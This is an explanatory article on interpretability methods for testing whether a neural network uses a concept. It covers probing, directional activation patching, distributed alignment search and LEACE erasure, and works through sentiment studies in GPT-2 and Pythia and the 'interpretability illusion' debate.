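# Directional activation patching and amnesic erasure with LEACE: testing where a neural network uses a concept

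## Why finding a concept in a network does not show that the network uses it

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Probing, an older method in this field, can find a concept inside a network, such as the sentiment of a film review or the gender of a person, without showing that the network uses the concept to produce its output. Directional activation patching and amnesic patching are experiments that test for this use. In both, the experimenter stops the network partway through its computation, edits some of its internal numbers and lets the run continue. Directional patching gives the concept a different value, copied from another input. Amnesic patching removes the concept, for example with LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which computes the edit from a closed formula.

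### One sentence inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave such models prompts like "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". A model that has picked up the sentiment should continue with a word like "great". If "horrible" and "hated" replace "incredible" and "enjoyed", it should continue with a word like "terrible".

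In GPT-2 small, one of the models studied, each of the 16 or so tokens starts as a vector of 768 numbers, and the vectors then pass through 12 layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier token positions, and a multilayer perceptron processes each position separately. Both add their results to the vector at that position. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is called an activation, or state.

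The activation at the last word, "is", initially encodes little more than that word. By the final layer, it must contain the information the model needs to choose between "great" and "terrible", because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone. The model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model's layers must therefore move information about the sentiment of "incredible" from the adjective's position to the end of the sentence.

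### What a probe can establish

To look for sentiment in a model's activations, a researcher can run the model on many reviews labelled positive or negative, record the activation $h$ at one layer and position for each review, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from $h$. A linear probe is a classifier that computes $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ contains a weight for each number in $h$ and $b$ is a constant, and predicts "positive" if the result is greater than zero. If the probe does well on reviews not used to train it, the concept is decodable at that layer and position.

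A concept can be decodable from a network's activations even if the network does not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later layers may never use. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) encountered this problem with BERT, an early transformer that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The task depends on whether one noun is more general than another, as "plants" is more general than "flowers". They probed 36 activations for this relation, and the probes succeeded at 34, so the results gave almost no indication of which activations BERT used to produce its answer.

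*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a starker case. On trials where the model had just given a wrong answer, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct one with 73.9% accuracy, where chance was about 2%. The final layer therefore contained information about the correct answer that did not determine the model's output.

A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the concept. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that relies mainly on which word is present, and gets the category right because particular words tend to be nouns or verbs. A probe may also learn the task itself. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes Hewitt and Liang's 2019 remedy, which is to train the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels and report the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control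 task, which they named selectivity. This guards against an overly powerful probe, but it does not settle whether the network uses the concept, and the BERT probes above had high selectivity too.

Poor probe results can also mislead, because the network may still use the concept. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in images. Replacing certain middle-layer activations flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. Probes read the count easily from certain final-layer activations, but replacing those activations no longer changed the prediction.

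Even a direction that affects behaviour can mix used and unused parts. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B and split the activations it reads into thousands of separate features. Some features had both a large weight in the probe and a strong influence on the model's True/False output. Deleting a set of these changed up to 27% of answers. Deleting the same number of features with a large weight in the probe but little influence on the output changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%. The experiment covers only one probe in one model, but inspecting the probe's weights alone could not have revealed this difference.

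### The assumption that concepts are directions

Like linear probes, directional patching and LEACE assume the linear representation hypothesis, that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. If sentiment is a direction, positive and negative reviews differ along one line through the 768-dimensional space, and an activation's position on that line gives its sentiment as a single number. An experimenter can then change that number without changing the rest of the activation. LEACE removes the information that linear predictors can find, but information about the concept may remain in other forms.

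*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. For instance, several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because finding a feature that is not a direction does not rule out that others are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the strong version is almost certainly false for transformers, but that directions approximate many concepts well enough to be useful.

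Probe results also depend heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black or white" at each square reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine or yours", defined relative to the player about to move, reached 99%. Someone who had tried only the first definition might have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers who claim linearity to specify the model, location, feature and data, and to say whether the claim is about how a representation forms or how it is used.

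### Two causal questions

To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers need to intervene on it. One way is patching, in which they change the concept's value and check whether the output moves in a predicted direction. For example, if they change only the sentiment of an activation from a positive review, making it negative, a model that uses sentiment at that place should move from "great" towards "terrible".

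The other question is whether the network performs worse when the concept is removed. A model that needs a missing word's part of speech to guess the word should guess less accurately without that information. Amnesic patching tests for this drop in performance, but doesn't predict which new answer the model will give. Its results can differ from those of directional patching. If a network holds two copies of the same information, changing one may affect its behaviour even though it still performs well enough when one is removed.

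### Whole-state patching

The plainest way to change a value inside a network is to copy in the entire activation from another run. The base input is the one whose run the experimenter alters, and the source input supplies the replacement. The site is the layer and token position (or set of them) where the replacement happens. Whole-state patching then goes as follows:

1. Choose two inputs of equal length that differ in the matter of interest, for instance the "incredible/enjoyed" prompt as base and the "horrible/hated" prompt as source.
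2. Run the model on the source input and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the base input. At the chosen site, overwrite the activation with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and compare the output with that of the unaltered base run.

The choice of inputs determines what a patching experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre identifies the activations that carry the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the same prompt identifies those that carry the language. Neither experiment can detect information that its two inputs share. A whole-state patch also transfers every difference between the inputs, so patching between "horrible" and "incredible" changes the word identity as well as the judgement.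 Patching a single direction is an attempt to transfer only the judgement.

Which input serves as base also matters. If only one of the two prompts elicits the behaviour under study, copying an activation from that prompt into the other tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, restoring one brings it back, but disrupting one has no effect because the other still works. If the behaviour needs both components, disrupting one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back.

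Researchers usually repeat the patch at every layer and position and plot the effects as a grid to localise the relevant information within the computation. For a prompt of 16 tokens and a model of 12 layers, this takes 192 patched runs. At the start of the computation, only the positions of the differing words can have an effect, and at the end, only the final position can. The grid is most informative between these two points. Tigges and colleagues traced the route in GPT-2 small and found that sentiment travelled directly from the adjective and verb to the final position, but that attention heads also gathered it at the second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own, and later heads read it from there.

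Such maps depend on how the experimenter produces the contrast. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated a well-known experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. When they disrupted the subject of the sentence with random noise, the map had a clear peak around layer 16. The peak hardly stood out when they replaced the subject with a similar one; it was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text doesn't produce, and recommend swapping in similar words instead.

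### Measuring the effect

A small example shows how the common measures work. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that after "The nurse said that", a GPT-2 model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. After "The man said that", it gives them 31.5% and 2.4%. In this example, the nurse sentence is the base and the man sentence is the source. The last two rows show invented results for patches at two sites, A and B.

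| Run | "he" | "she" | Logit difference | Share of gap closed | Answer flipped? | KL divergence from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (nurse) | 3.1% | 22.4% | −1.98 | 0% | – | 0 |
| Source (man) | 31.5% | 2.4% | 2.57 | 100% | – | 0.52 |
| Patch A | 14% | 12% | 0.15 | 47% | yes | 0.10 |
| Patch B | 9% | 15% | −0.51 | 32% | no | 0.04 |

The logit difference is the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she", which equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Zhang and Nanda scale it so that 0 stands for the unpatched base run and 1 for the source run. Patch A moves the difference from −1.98 to 0.15, which covers 2.13 of the 4.55 gap between the two runs, or 47%.

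The share of answers flipped counts only the cases in which the preferred answer changes. Here, one of the two patches flipped the answer, although patch B had about two-thirds the effect of patch A. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) favors the logit measure because a flip count ignores any effect too small to change the answer. The advantage of counting flips is that they describe what a user of the model would see.

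Task accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. If a model gets 90 of 100 items right before an edit and 70 after it, its accuracy has dropped by 20 points. An edit can flip a model's answers between True and False without making them more truthful. In one test on 800 statements, Tiwari and colleagues turned 86 answers from True to False and 4 from False to True. The model had been instructed to deceive, and its accuracy of 40% did not rise.

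Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole probability distributions. For a distribution $P$ before the edit and $Q$ after it, it is the sum of $P \ln(P/Q)$ over all possible next tokens, and it is zero when the two are identical. The table treats every word other than "he" and "she" as a single outcome, so its values may be lower than the true divergence but never higher. A large value shows that the edit disturbed the output, but a crude edit will do that whether or not the concept mattered. Removal experiments rely on task accuracy and KL divergence because they have no source input, and so no gap between the original and source outputs to close.

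### Where the tests came from

Researchers have run experiments that alter a network's activations since at least 2018, but Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, date the wider popularity of these experiments to 2020 and the work of Vig and colleagues. Vig and colleagues borrowed causal mediation analysis from statistics. A drug may affect a patient directly, and also indirectly, by causing a headache for which the patient takes aspirin. Mediation analysis separates the two effects. Vig and colleagues treated parts of the network as mediators, like the aspirin in this example. They kept "nurse" in the input, set a neuron to the value it takes for "man", and measured how much the model's pronoun prediction changed. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them. The method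 suits networks better than patients because an experimenter can run the same input again under any treatment.

In the same year, Geiger and colleagues introduced the interchange intervention, which adds a stricter test to whole-state patching. They wrote down a simple algorithm they thought BERT might implement, then tested whether swapping activations changed BERT's output exactly as swapping the corresponding variable changed the algorithm's. At one promising site, they tried every pair of their 2,678 examples, about seven million swaps. They found four groups, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, within which every swap matched the algorithm. Their search for such groups was not exhaustive, so larger ones may exist, but the result is far more modest than the near-universal success of their probes.

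In *Amnesic Probing* (2020, journal version 2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues erased linguistic properties from BERT's activations with a forerunner of LEACE. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much erasing that property hurt BERT's performance. By 2023, Geiger and other colleagues had extended the interchange intervention, which swaps activations between runs on different inputs, from whole activations to directions within them, and Tigges and colleagues had named the one-dimensional case "directional activation patching".

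## Patching a single direction

Directional patching copies one number from the source run into the base run and leaves the rest of the base activation unchanged. The experimenter first has to find the direction along which the concept lies, which is much of the work.

### The procedure

The concept direction $d$ is a vector of length 1 with as many entries as the activation. Multiplying each entry of an activation $h$ by the matching entry of $d$ and adding up the products gives $d^\top h$, the activation's position along the direction. As in whole-state patching, the experimenter pairs two inputs, records the source activation $h_s$ at the chosen site and then runs the model on the base input. But instead of overwriting the base activation $h_b$ completely, the experimenter replaces it with

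$$h_b + d\,d^\top (h_s - h_b),$$

lets the run finish and scores the output. The experimenter repeats this over many pairs, and again with random directions in place of $d$.

In the formula, $d^\top (h_s - h_b)$ is the distance between the two activations along the direction $d$. Multiplying this number by $d$ gives a vector of that length along $d$.

Suppose activations had only two entries, with $h_b = (-2, 5)$, $h_s = (3, 1)$ and $d = (0.8, 0.6)$. The base's position along $d$ is $0.8 \times (-2) + 0.6 \times 5 = 1.4$, and the source's is $0.8 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 1 = 3.0$. The patch moves the base activation by 1.6 along $d$, which adds $(1.28, 0.96)$ and gives $(-0.72, 5.96)$. The new position along $d$ is 3.0, as in the source. The position along the perpendicular direction $(-0.6, 0.8)$ stays at 5.2, although the source's is −1.0. Both entries changed, so replacing a single neuron's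 value could not have produced this edit.

Reversing the sign of $d$ doesn't change the patch, so it doesn't matter which end of the line is called "positive". The length of $d$ does matter, because doubling it would make the formula move the activation four times as far.

Some concepts need more than one number. The circle of the days of the week, for instance, lies in a plane. For a subspace of $k$ directions, the experimenter puts $k$ mutually perpendicular unit vectors into the columns of a matrix $V$ and replaces $h_b$ with

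$$h_b + V V^\top (h_s - h_b),$$

which copies $k$ numbers. If $k$ equals the full dimension of the activation, 768 in GPT-2 small, this becomes a whole-state patch. A larger $k$ gives the patch more ways to succeed, but success then reveals less about which information mattered.

Scoring works as it does for whole-state patches. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how language models follow conditional rules in a prompt, applies the same share-of-gap formula to full activations and to subspaces. It counts a flip only if the two candidate answers together keep at least 30% of the probability. This avoids a common artefact, in which a patch that disrupts the output can leave both answers with almost no probability and still put the wrong one slightly ahead.

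### Patching, deleting and steering

Researchers use concept directions for two other edits that are easy to confuse with patching. Directional ablation deletes the component along $d$. Steering adds a fixed multiple of $d$, whatever the activation's starting position. Here are all three on the activation from the worked case, with a steering multiple of 4:

| Edit | New activation | Result | Position along $d$ |
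|---|---|---|---|
| None | $h_b$ | (−2, 5) | 1.4 |
| Directional patching | $h_b + d\,d^\top (h_s - h_b)$ | (−0.72, 5.96) | 3.0 |
| Directional ablation | $h_b - d\,d^\top h_b$ | (−3.12, 4.16) | 0 |
| Steering | $h_b + 4d$ | (1.2, 7.4) | 5.4 |

Ablation needs no source input, and it tests whether the network does worse without the component. But zero is not always a neutral value. If every activation at a site lies near 10 along $d$, setting one to 0 makes it highly unusual, so some researchers use the dataset average instead. Deleting one direction also may not remove all the information a linear probe could use to detect the concept, a problem LEACE solves.

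Patching sets the position along $d$ to a value that occurred in a real run, while steering can move it beyond any such value. Tigges and colleagues steered GPT-2 small as it continued an enthusiastic film review, adding increasingly negative multiples of their sentiment direction. The continuations gradually became more negative, and were extremely negative by a multiple of −17. The researchers were wary of pushing activations outside their usual range, and treated the result as support for their patching experiments.

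All three edits keep part of the old activation, whereas a whole-state patch discards all of it. Standard causal theory deals with interventions that replace a variable's mechanism entirely. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) extends the theory to interventions that transform the old mechanism into a new one, so that one framework covers patching, concept erasure and steering.

An experimenter can also choose the new position instead of taking it from a source. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) did this in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* for verb bias, which is how strongly a verb favours "gave her a book" over "gave a book to her" or the reverse. Their steering vectors were averages of Llama-2-13B's activations at the verb after several example sentences. Adding such a vector at the verb of a new sentence makes the model more likely to reuse the examples' structure.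 They used the vectors for 22 verbs to find a direction that predicts each verb's bias on a scale from 0 to 1. They then moved each vector along this direction by the smallest step that would produce a chosen prediction.

In the unedited vectors, the more a verb favoured the "to her" structure, the more its vector pushed the model towards that structure. When Zhou and colleagues changed each bias $b$ to $1 - b$, the relation reversed. When they set every bias to 0, or every bias to 1, the differences between verbs almost disappeared. This graded response is stronger evidence than a single flip, because a crude disturbance would be unlikely to produce it.

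When two concepts are not opposite ends of one direction, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) deletes one and adds the other. It pairs two fill-in-the-blank prompts that use the same relation but involve different intermediate concepts. In the first prompt's run, it deletes the first concept's component and adds the second concept's direction. The experimenter sets the amount added from a measurement on the unedited second prompt, and so cannot tune it until the answer changes. The control adds the same amount of a random direction.

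### Finding the direction

A direction belongs to a particular layer, so the first step is to choose where to look. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) proposes using whole-state patching for this. It patched 30 pairs of prompts at every layer and token position of GPT-2 small and used the results to decide where to extract features.

Tigges and colleagues compared five ways of getting a direction from activations recorded on positive and negative prompts:

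- **Difference of means:** subtract the average activation of the negative prompts from that of the positive ones.
- **K-means:** sort the activations into two clusters without using the labels, and take the line between the cluster centres.
- **Principal component analysis (PCA):** take the direction along which the activations vary most, again without labels.
- **Logistic regression:** train a linear probe to separate positive from negative, and take its weights.
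- **Distributed alignment search (DAS):** train the direction so that patching along it changes the model's output as intended.

The experimenter then scales the result to length 1. All the methods except DAS use only the activations, not the model's output, so they describe how positive and negative prompts differ inside the network, and patching independently tests whether that difference affects the output. K-means and PCA also need prompts that vary in little besides the concept. In a mixed collection of text, the largest variation might be in topic or sentence length.

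*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DAS and illustrates it with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output True only if both are 1. Input (1, 0) produces the hidden activation (0.94, 0.34), and input (0, 1) produces (−0.34, 0.94). The network adds the two hidden numbers, subtracts 1.8, and outputs True if the result is above zero.

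With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the first input's value should turn the answer from False to True. Patching along the direction (0.94, 0.34) does this, giving the activation (0.60, 1.28) and a sum of 0.08. Copying only the first neuron gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays False. This failure doesn't show that the network lacks a separate representation of its first input, because the network represents the two inputs along separate directions rotated 20° from its neurons.

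In a real network nobody knows the rotation, so DAS learns it:

1. Write down a simple algorithm that the network might implement, and pick one of its variables.
2. For a base and a source input, work out what the algorithm would output if that variable took its value from the source.
3. Multiply both activations by a rotation matrix $R$, copy the first $k$ coordinates from source to base, and rotate back.
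4. Finish the run and compare the output with the algorithm's.
5. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, leaving the network's own weights fixed, and repeat over many pairs.

The learned subspace is spanned by the $k$ directions that $R$ maps to the first $k$ coordinates, and step 3 is the subspace formula in another notation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general version that allows any learnable, invertible map in place of the rotation. In the original method, the researcher has to find a suitable $k$ by trial. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns $k$ along with the rotation.

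Geiger and colleagues measure success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. They trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match within both pairs or within neither. DAS found subspaces for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" with 100% accuracy. It also reached 100% on the word-entailment data from the 2020 BERT study, for a variable recording whether one word entails the other.

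The two perfect scores had different explanations. In the matching task, Geiger and colleagues could not break the learned representation down into representations of the individual items, so the network had computed the relation itself. In the entailment task, they could break it down into the identities of the two words, and the model had not yet computed whether one entailed the other. A DAS subspace can therefore pass the patching test for a concept while containing only the inputs from which later layers compute it.

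### The sentiment study

The sentiment study by Tigges and colleagues is still a good guide to what directional patching can do. They used GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They fitted the directions on the templated film reviews, using 55 adjectives for fitting and 30 for testing. They fitted only on activations at the adjective and held out those at the verb.

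To test on natural text, they used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews with human sentiment labels for every phrase. They excluded the 17% of test phrases that Pythia-1.4b misclassified, then matched phrases with the same number of tokens to make 460 pairs.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five methods gave similar directions. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.73 between DAS and k-means to 0.99 between logistic regression and difference of means. A random direction scored at most 0.02 with any of them. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five approximate one underlying direction. That is reasonable given how unlikely such agreement is in 768 dimensions, but a cosine of 0.73 still corresponds to an angle of 43°, and the directions did not work equally well in Pythia-1.4b:

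| Method | Logit gap closed, templates | Logit gap closed, real reviews | Answers flipped, templates | Answers flipped, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 1 dimension | 109.8% | 47.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| DAS, 2 dimensions | 110.4% | 42.8% | 95.5% | 49.0% |
| DAS, 3 dimensions | 110.2% | 35.9% | 95.5% | 39.4% |
| Difference of means | 73.9% | 27.5% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 30.8% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
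| K-means | 67.2% | 22.1% | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 17.8% | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Even the directions found by k-means and PCA, which use no sentiment labels, closed over 60% of the gap on the templates by changing one number per activation. Random directions did almost nothing, so the effect cannot come only from disturbing the activations. Each figure is for the method's best layer, which slightly inflates all the results, including those for random directions.

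DAS's lead should be interpreted with care because DAS was trained on the logit difference after patching, which is also the score in the first two columns. Its scores above 100% mean that the patched run went further than the source run, which can happen when a trained direction has effects that the network doesn't ordinarily produce. On real reviews, DAS kept its lead but closed less than half the gap. Adding dimensions made no real difference on the templates and lowered the score on real reviews, as one would expect if the extra dimensions fitted quirks of the templates.

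Tigges and colleagues compared patching one direction with patching all directions in GPT-2 small. They patched the attention heads responsible for the film-review task, at the adjective and verb. Patching along the sentiment direction alone flipped 58.3% of answers and changed the logit difference by 54.8%, while patching along all directions flipped 97% and changed it by 75%. The single direction therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of the change in logit difference, but only about 60% of the flips.

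When the researchers took directions from the templates and tested them on the treebank, patching worked best near the middle of the model. If the direction only recorded which words sound positive, they would have expected the first or last layer to do best. They speculate that middle layers hold a more abstract notion of sentiment. Negation in GPT-2 small fits this reading, because in phrases like "Don't doubt it", the position of "doubt" along the direction starts out negative and turns positive some layers later. Depending on the method, 78% to 100% of 27 such examples changed sign.

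A single profile for "sentiment" may hide differences between negative and positive sentiment. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) uses whole-state patching to find the layer that most affects the model's output for each prompt, and reports that negative and positive valence peak at different layers.

Tigges and colleagues then deleted the direction instead of patching it. They gave Pythia-2.8b treebank reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Deleting the DAS direction at every token and layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy (38 of 50 points). Deleting random directions changed accuracy by less than one percent.

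Deleting the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, which was 36% of the above-chance accuracy and nearly half of the total loss. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have been storing the sentiment of the preceding words there. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with an average comma activation lowered accuracy by 19 points, only one point more, so sentiment seems to have been nearly all the information at the commas that the model used for the task.

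The commas matter when choosing where to patch, because patching only the words before them can miss about half of the effect. In a second experiment, Pythia-2.8b read stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, then predicted how one of them would feel about an invitation. Whole-state patches to the attention heads' values reduced the logit difference by 75% when they covered the full phrases, including the commas, by 38% when they covered only the words before the commas, and by 37% when they covered only the commas.

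### What the method assumes

A directional patch copies whatever lies along $d$, so the two inputs should differ along $d$ only in the concept. Template pairs come close to this because the experimenter replaces only two words. The paired treebank reviews have the same number of tokens but can differ in subject, so one may be about acting and the other about plot. If some of that difference lies along $d$, the patch copies it too, which may partly explain the lower scores on real reviews.

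The token positions in the source and the base must also correspond. In the templates, the adjective is always at the same position in both. In real reviews, a patch at the sixth token may copy the sentiment of "dull" onto "the". Tigges and colleagues matched phrases by length to make such mismatches less likely, but this cannot rule them out. A weak result on natural text may therefore come from patching the wrong word, even if the direction is right.

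The third assumption is that the concept lies along one direction. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) found a direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that separates commonsense statements about causes from ones that defy common sense. Changing only the activation's position along that direction was not enough to flip the model's yes/no answers, but copying the whole state from a matched commonsense question corrected 57.1% of the 42 items the model had got wrong. The concept might occupy several directions, or the answer might depend on something else in the state. The site was the last token at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, so the copied state may already have contained most of the answer to the matched question. The failure of the one-direction patch therefore does not by itself show that the model ignores the concept.

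A successful patch can also be interpreted in more than one way. Tigges and colleagues point out that one "sentiment" direction running from negative to positive is hard to distinguish from two directions, one for positive words and one for negative words. They also found a direction for emotionally charged words of either kind. Adding the sentiment direction to it gives "positive", and subtracting the sentiment direction gives "negative", so the same plane can be described either way. They suspect that sentiment could split further into more specific features.

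Finally, the direction has to work beyond the data that produced it. Outside film reviews, the evidence from this study is mostly correlational. GPT-4 labelled words from general web text that lay at the extremes of the directions in GPT-2 small, and its labels agreed with the directions for 78% to 89% of the words. Humans checked the labels only cursorily. The patching results in Pythia-1.4b used film reviews both to find the directions and to test them, so the result for DAS fell from 109.8% to 47.0% even though the subject stayed the same.

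## When a patched direction does more than the network does

A directional patch combines values from two runs, so it can change the output through a route that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. The patch then shows only that the network can use the direction, not that it normally does. The risk is greatest for learned directions, such as those from DAS, because training rewards any direction that changes the output as intended, whatever the route.

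### A direction that works for the wrong reason

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda, uses a network with three hidden neurons to illustrate the problem. The network takes in a number $x$ and outputs the same number. Its hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, and the first neuron has no connection to it.

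The third neuron carries the signal. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, copying the third neuron turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(1, 0, 5)$, and the output changes from 1 to 5.

Patching along $d = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ has the same effect, even though it does not change the third neuron. The source and base activations differ by $(4, 0, 4)$, which has a component of $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $d$, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$. The activation becomes $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

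The direction $d$ combines two neurons that have no effect on the output when patched separately. The first is causally disconnected, so it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, which means it doesn't vary with the input. When $d$ is patched, the difference in the disconnected neuron determines how far the activation moves, and half of that movement goes into the dormant neuron. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They prove that, for a perfectly dormant part, the effect is largest when the two parts have equal weight, as they do here.

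### The illusion in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small completes "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) traced how the model does this task, which they named indirect object identification. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) detect the repeated name and write a signal about its position to the residual stream at the last token. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it.

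The multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to train a direction in its 3,072 hidden activations. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names. Copying the position signal from one prompt to the other should make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary".

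They measure how much patching reduces the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. At a reduction of 100%, the model on average no longer prefers the right name, and above 100% it prefers the wrong one.

| Patched part | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
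| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP's hidden activations reach the rest of the network only through a matrix that turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation have no effect on anything later. Removing the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. Copying the whole MLP activation from the source prompt made the model slightly more confident in the right name. A patch along one direction inside the layer can therefore make it pass on a position signal that the layer as a whole doesn't pass on.

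Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test prompts used new names, objects, places and sentence templates. The researchers also repeated the training on an MLP with random weights, adding the change in its output to the real MLP's output, and found a direction with an even stronger effect. They conclude that the effect depends more on the layer's position in the network than on anything the layer has learned. In their view, such directions probably exist in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

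The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, which here means the part not used by the three main heads that copy the name. It also pointed in a similar direction to the gradient of those heads' attention (cosine similarity 0.78). All updates to a token position pass through the residual stream, so a signal cannot bypass the patch at that position. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running DAS there and checking the result with other experiments.

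### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Their main argument is that the test for an illusion would also classify good explanations as illusory. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron is the direction $(0, 0, 1)$. It splits into $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which has no effect on the output, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which does. Patching with the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the intended change. The direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as correct is therefore illusory by this test.

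The 20% figure depends on leaving $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ at its length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line it spans, which means scaling it to length 1, and the patch then gives the full 5. But the scaled test doesn't work in this network either. The illusory direction also passes it, because the network has only one output and so the connected parts of both directions lie on the same line. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 outputs.

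Wu and colleagues also argue that the directions along which inputs make activations vary need not be the directions that later weights respond to. Even a representation that the network uses will normally have a component that later weights do not respond to. They therefore regard dependence on such a disconnected component as ordinary in networks, and would treat well-supported cases as evidence of latent causal structure.

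Makelov and colleagues concede part of this. Rotating the axes of the three-neuron network turns the illusory direction into the one that carries the signal, while one of the other two becomes disconnected and the other dormant. But they argue that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix activations from MLPs and other components, which seem to do different jobs.

Wu and colleagues' second objection is that the effect is too small. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they consider a failure to find anything. In their own studies with DAS, the figure is often far higher, such as about 85% for Alpaca. They point out that a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 reduces the logit difference by about 50% without changing the answer.

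The model in that example was undecided to begin with. GPT-2 small, by contrast, preferred the right name by an average logit difference of about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1. Reducing that difference by 46.7% would lower the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, since several components normally carry the signal together and three effects of this size would change the answer.

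The third objection is about a second experiment, which tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and the effect again vanished without the disconnected part. But they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues note, a direction that simply returns the source's answer would pass this test. This is a serious weakness, but the name experiment doesn't have it.

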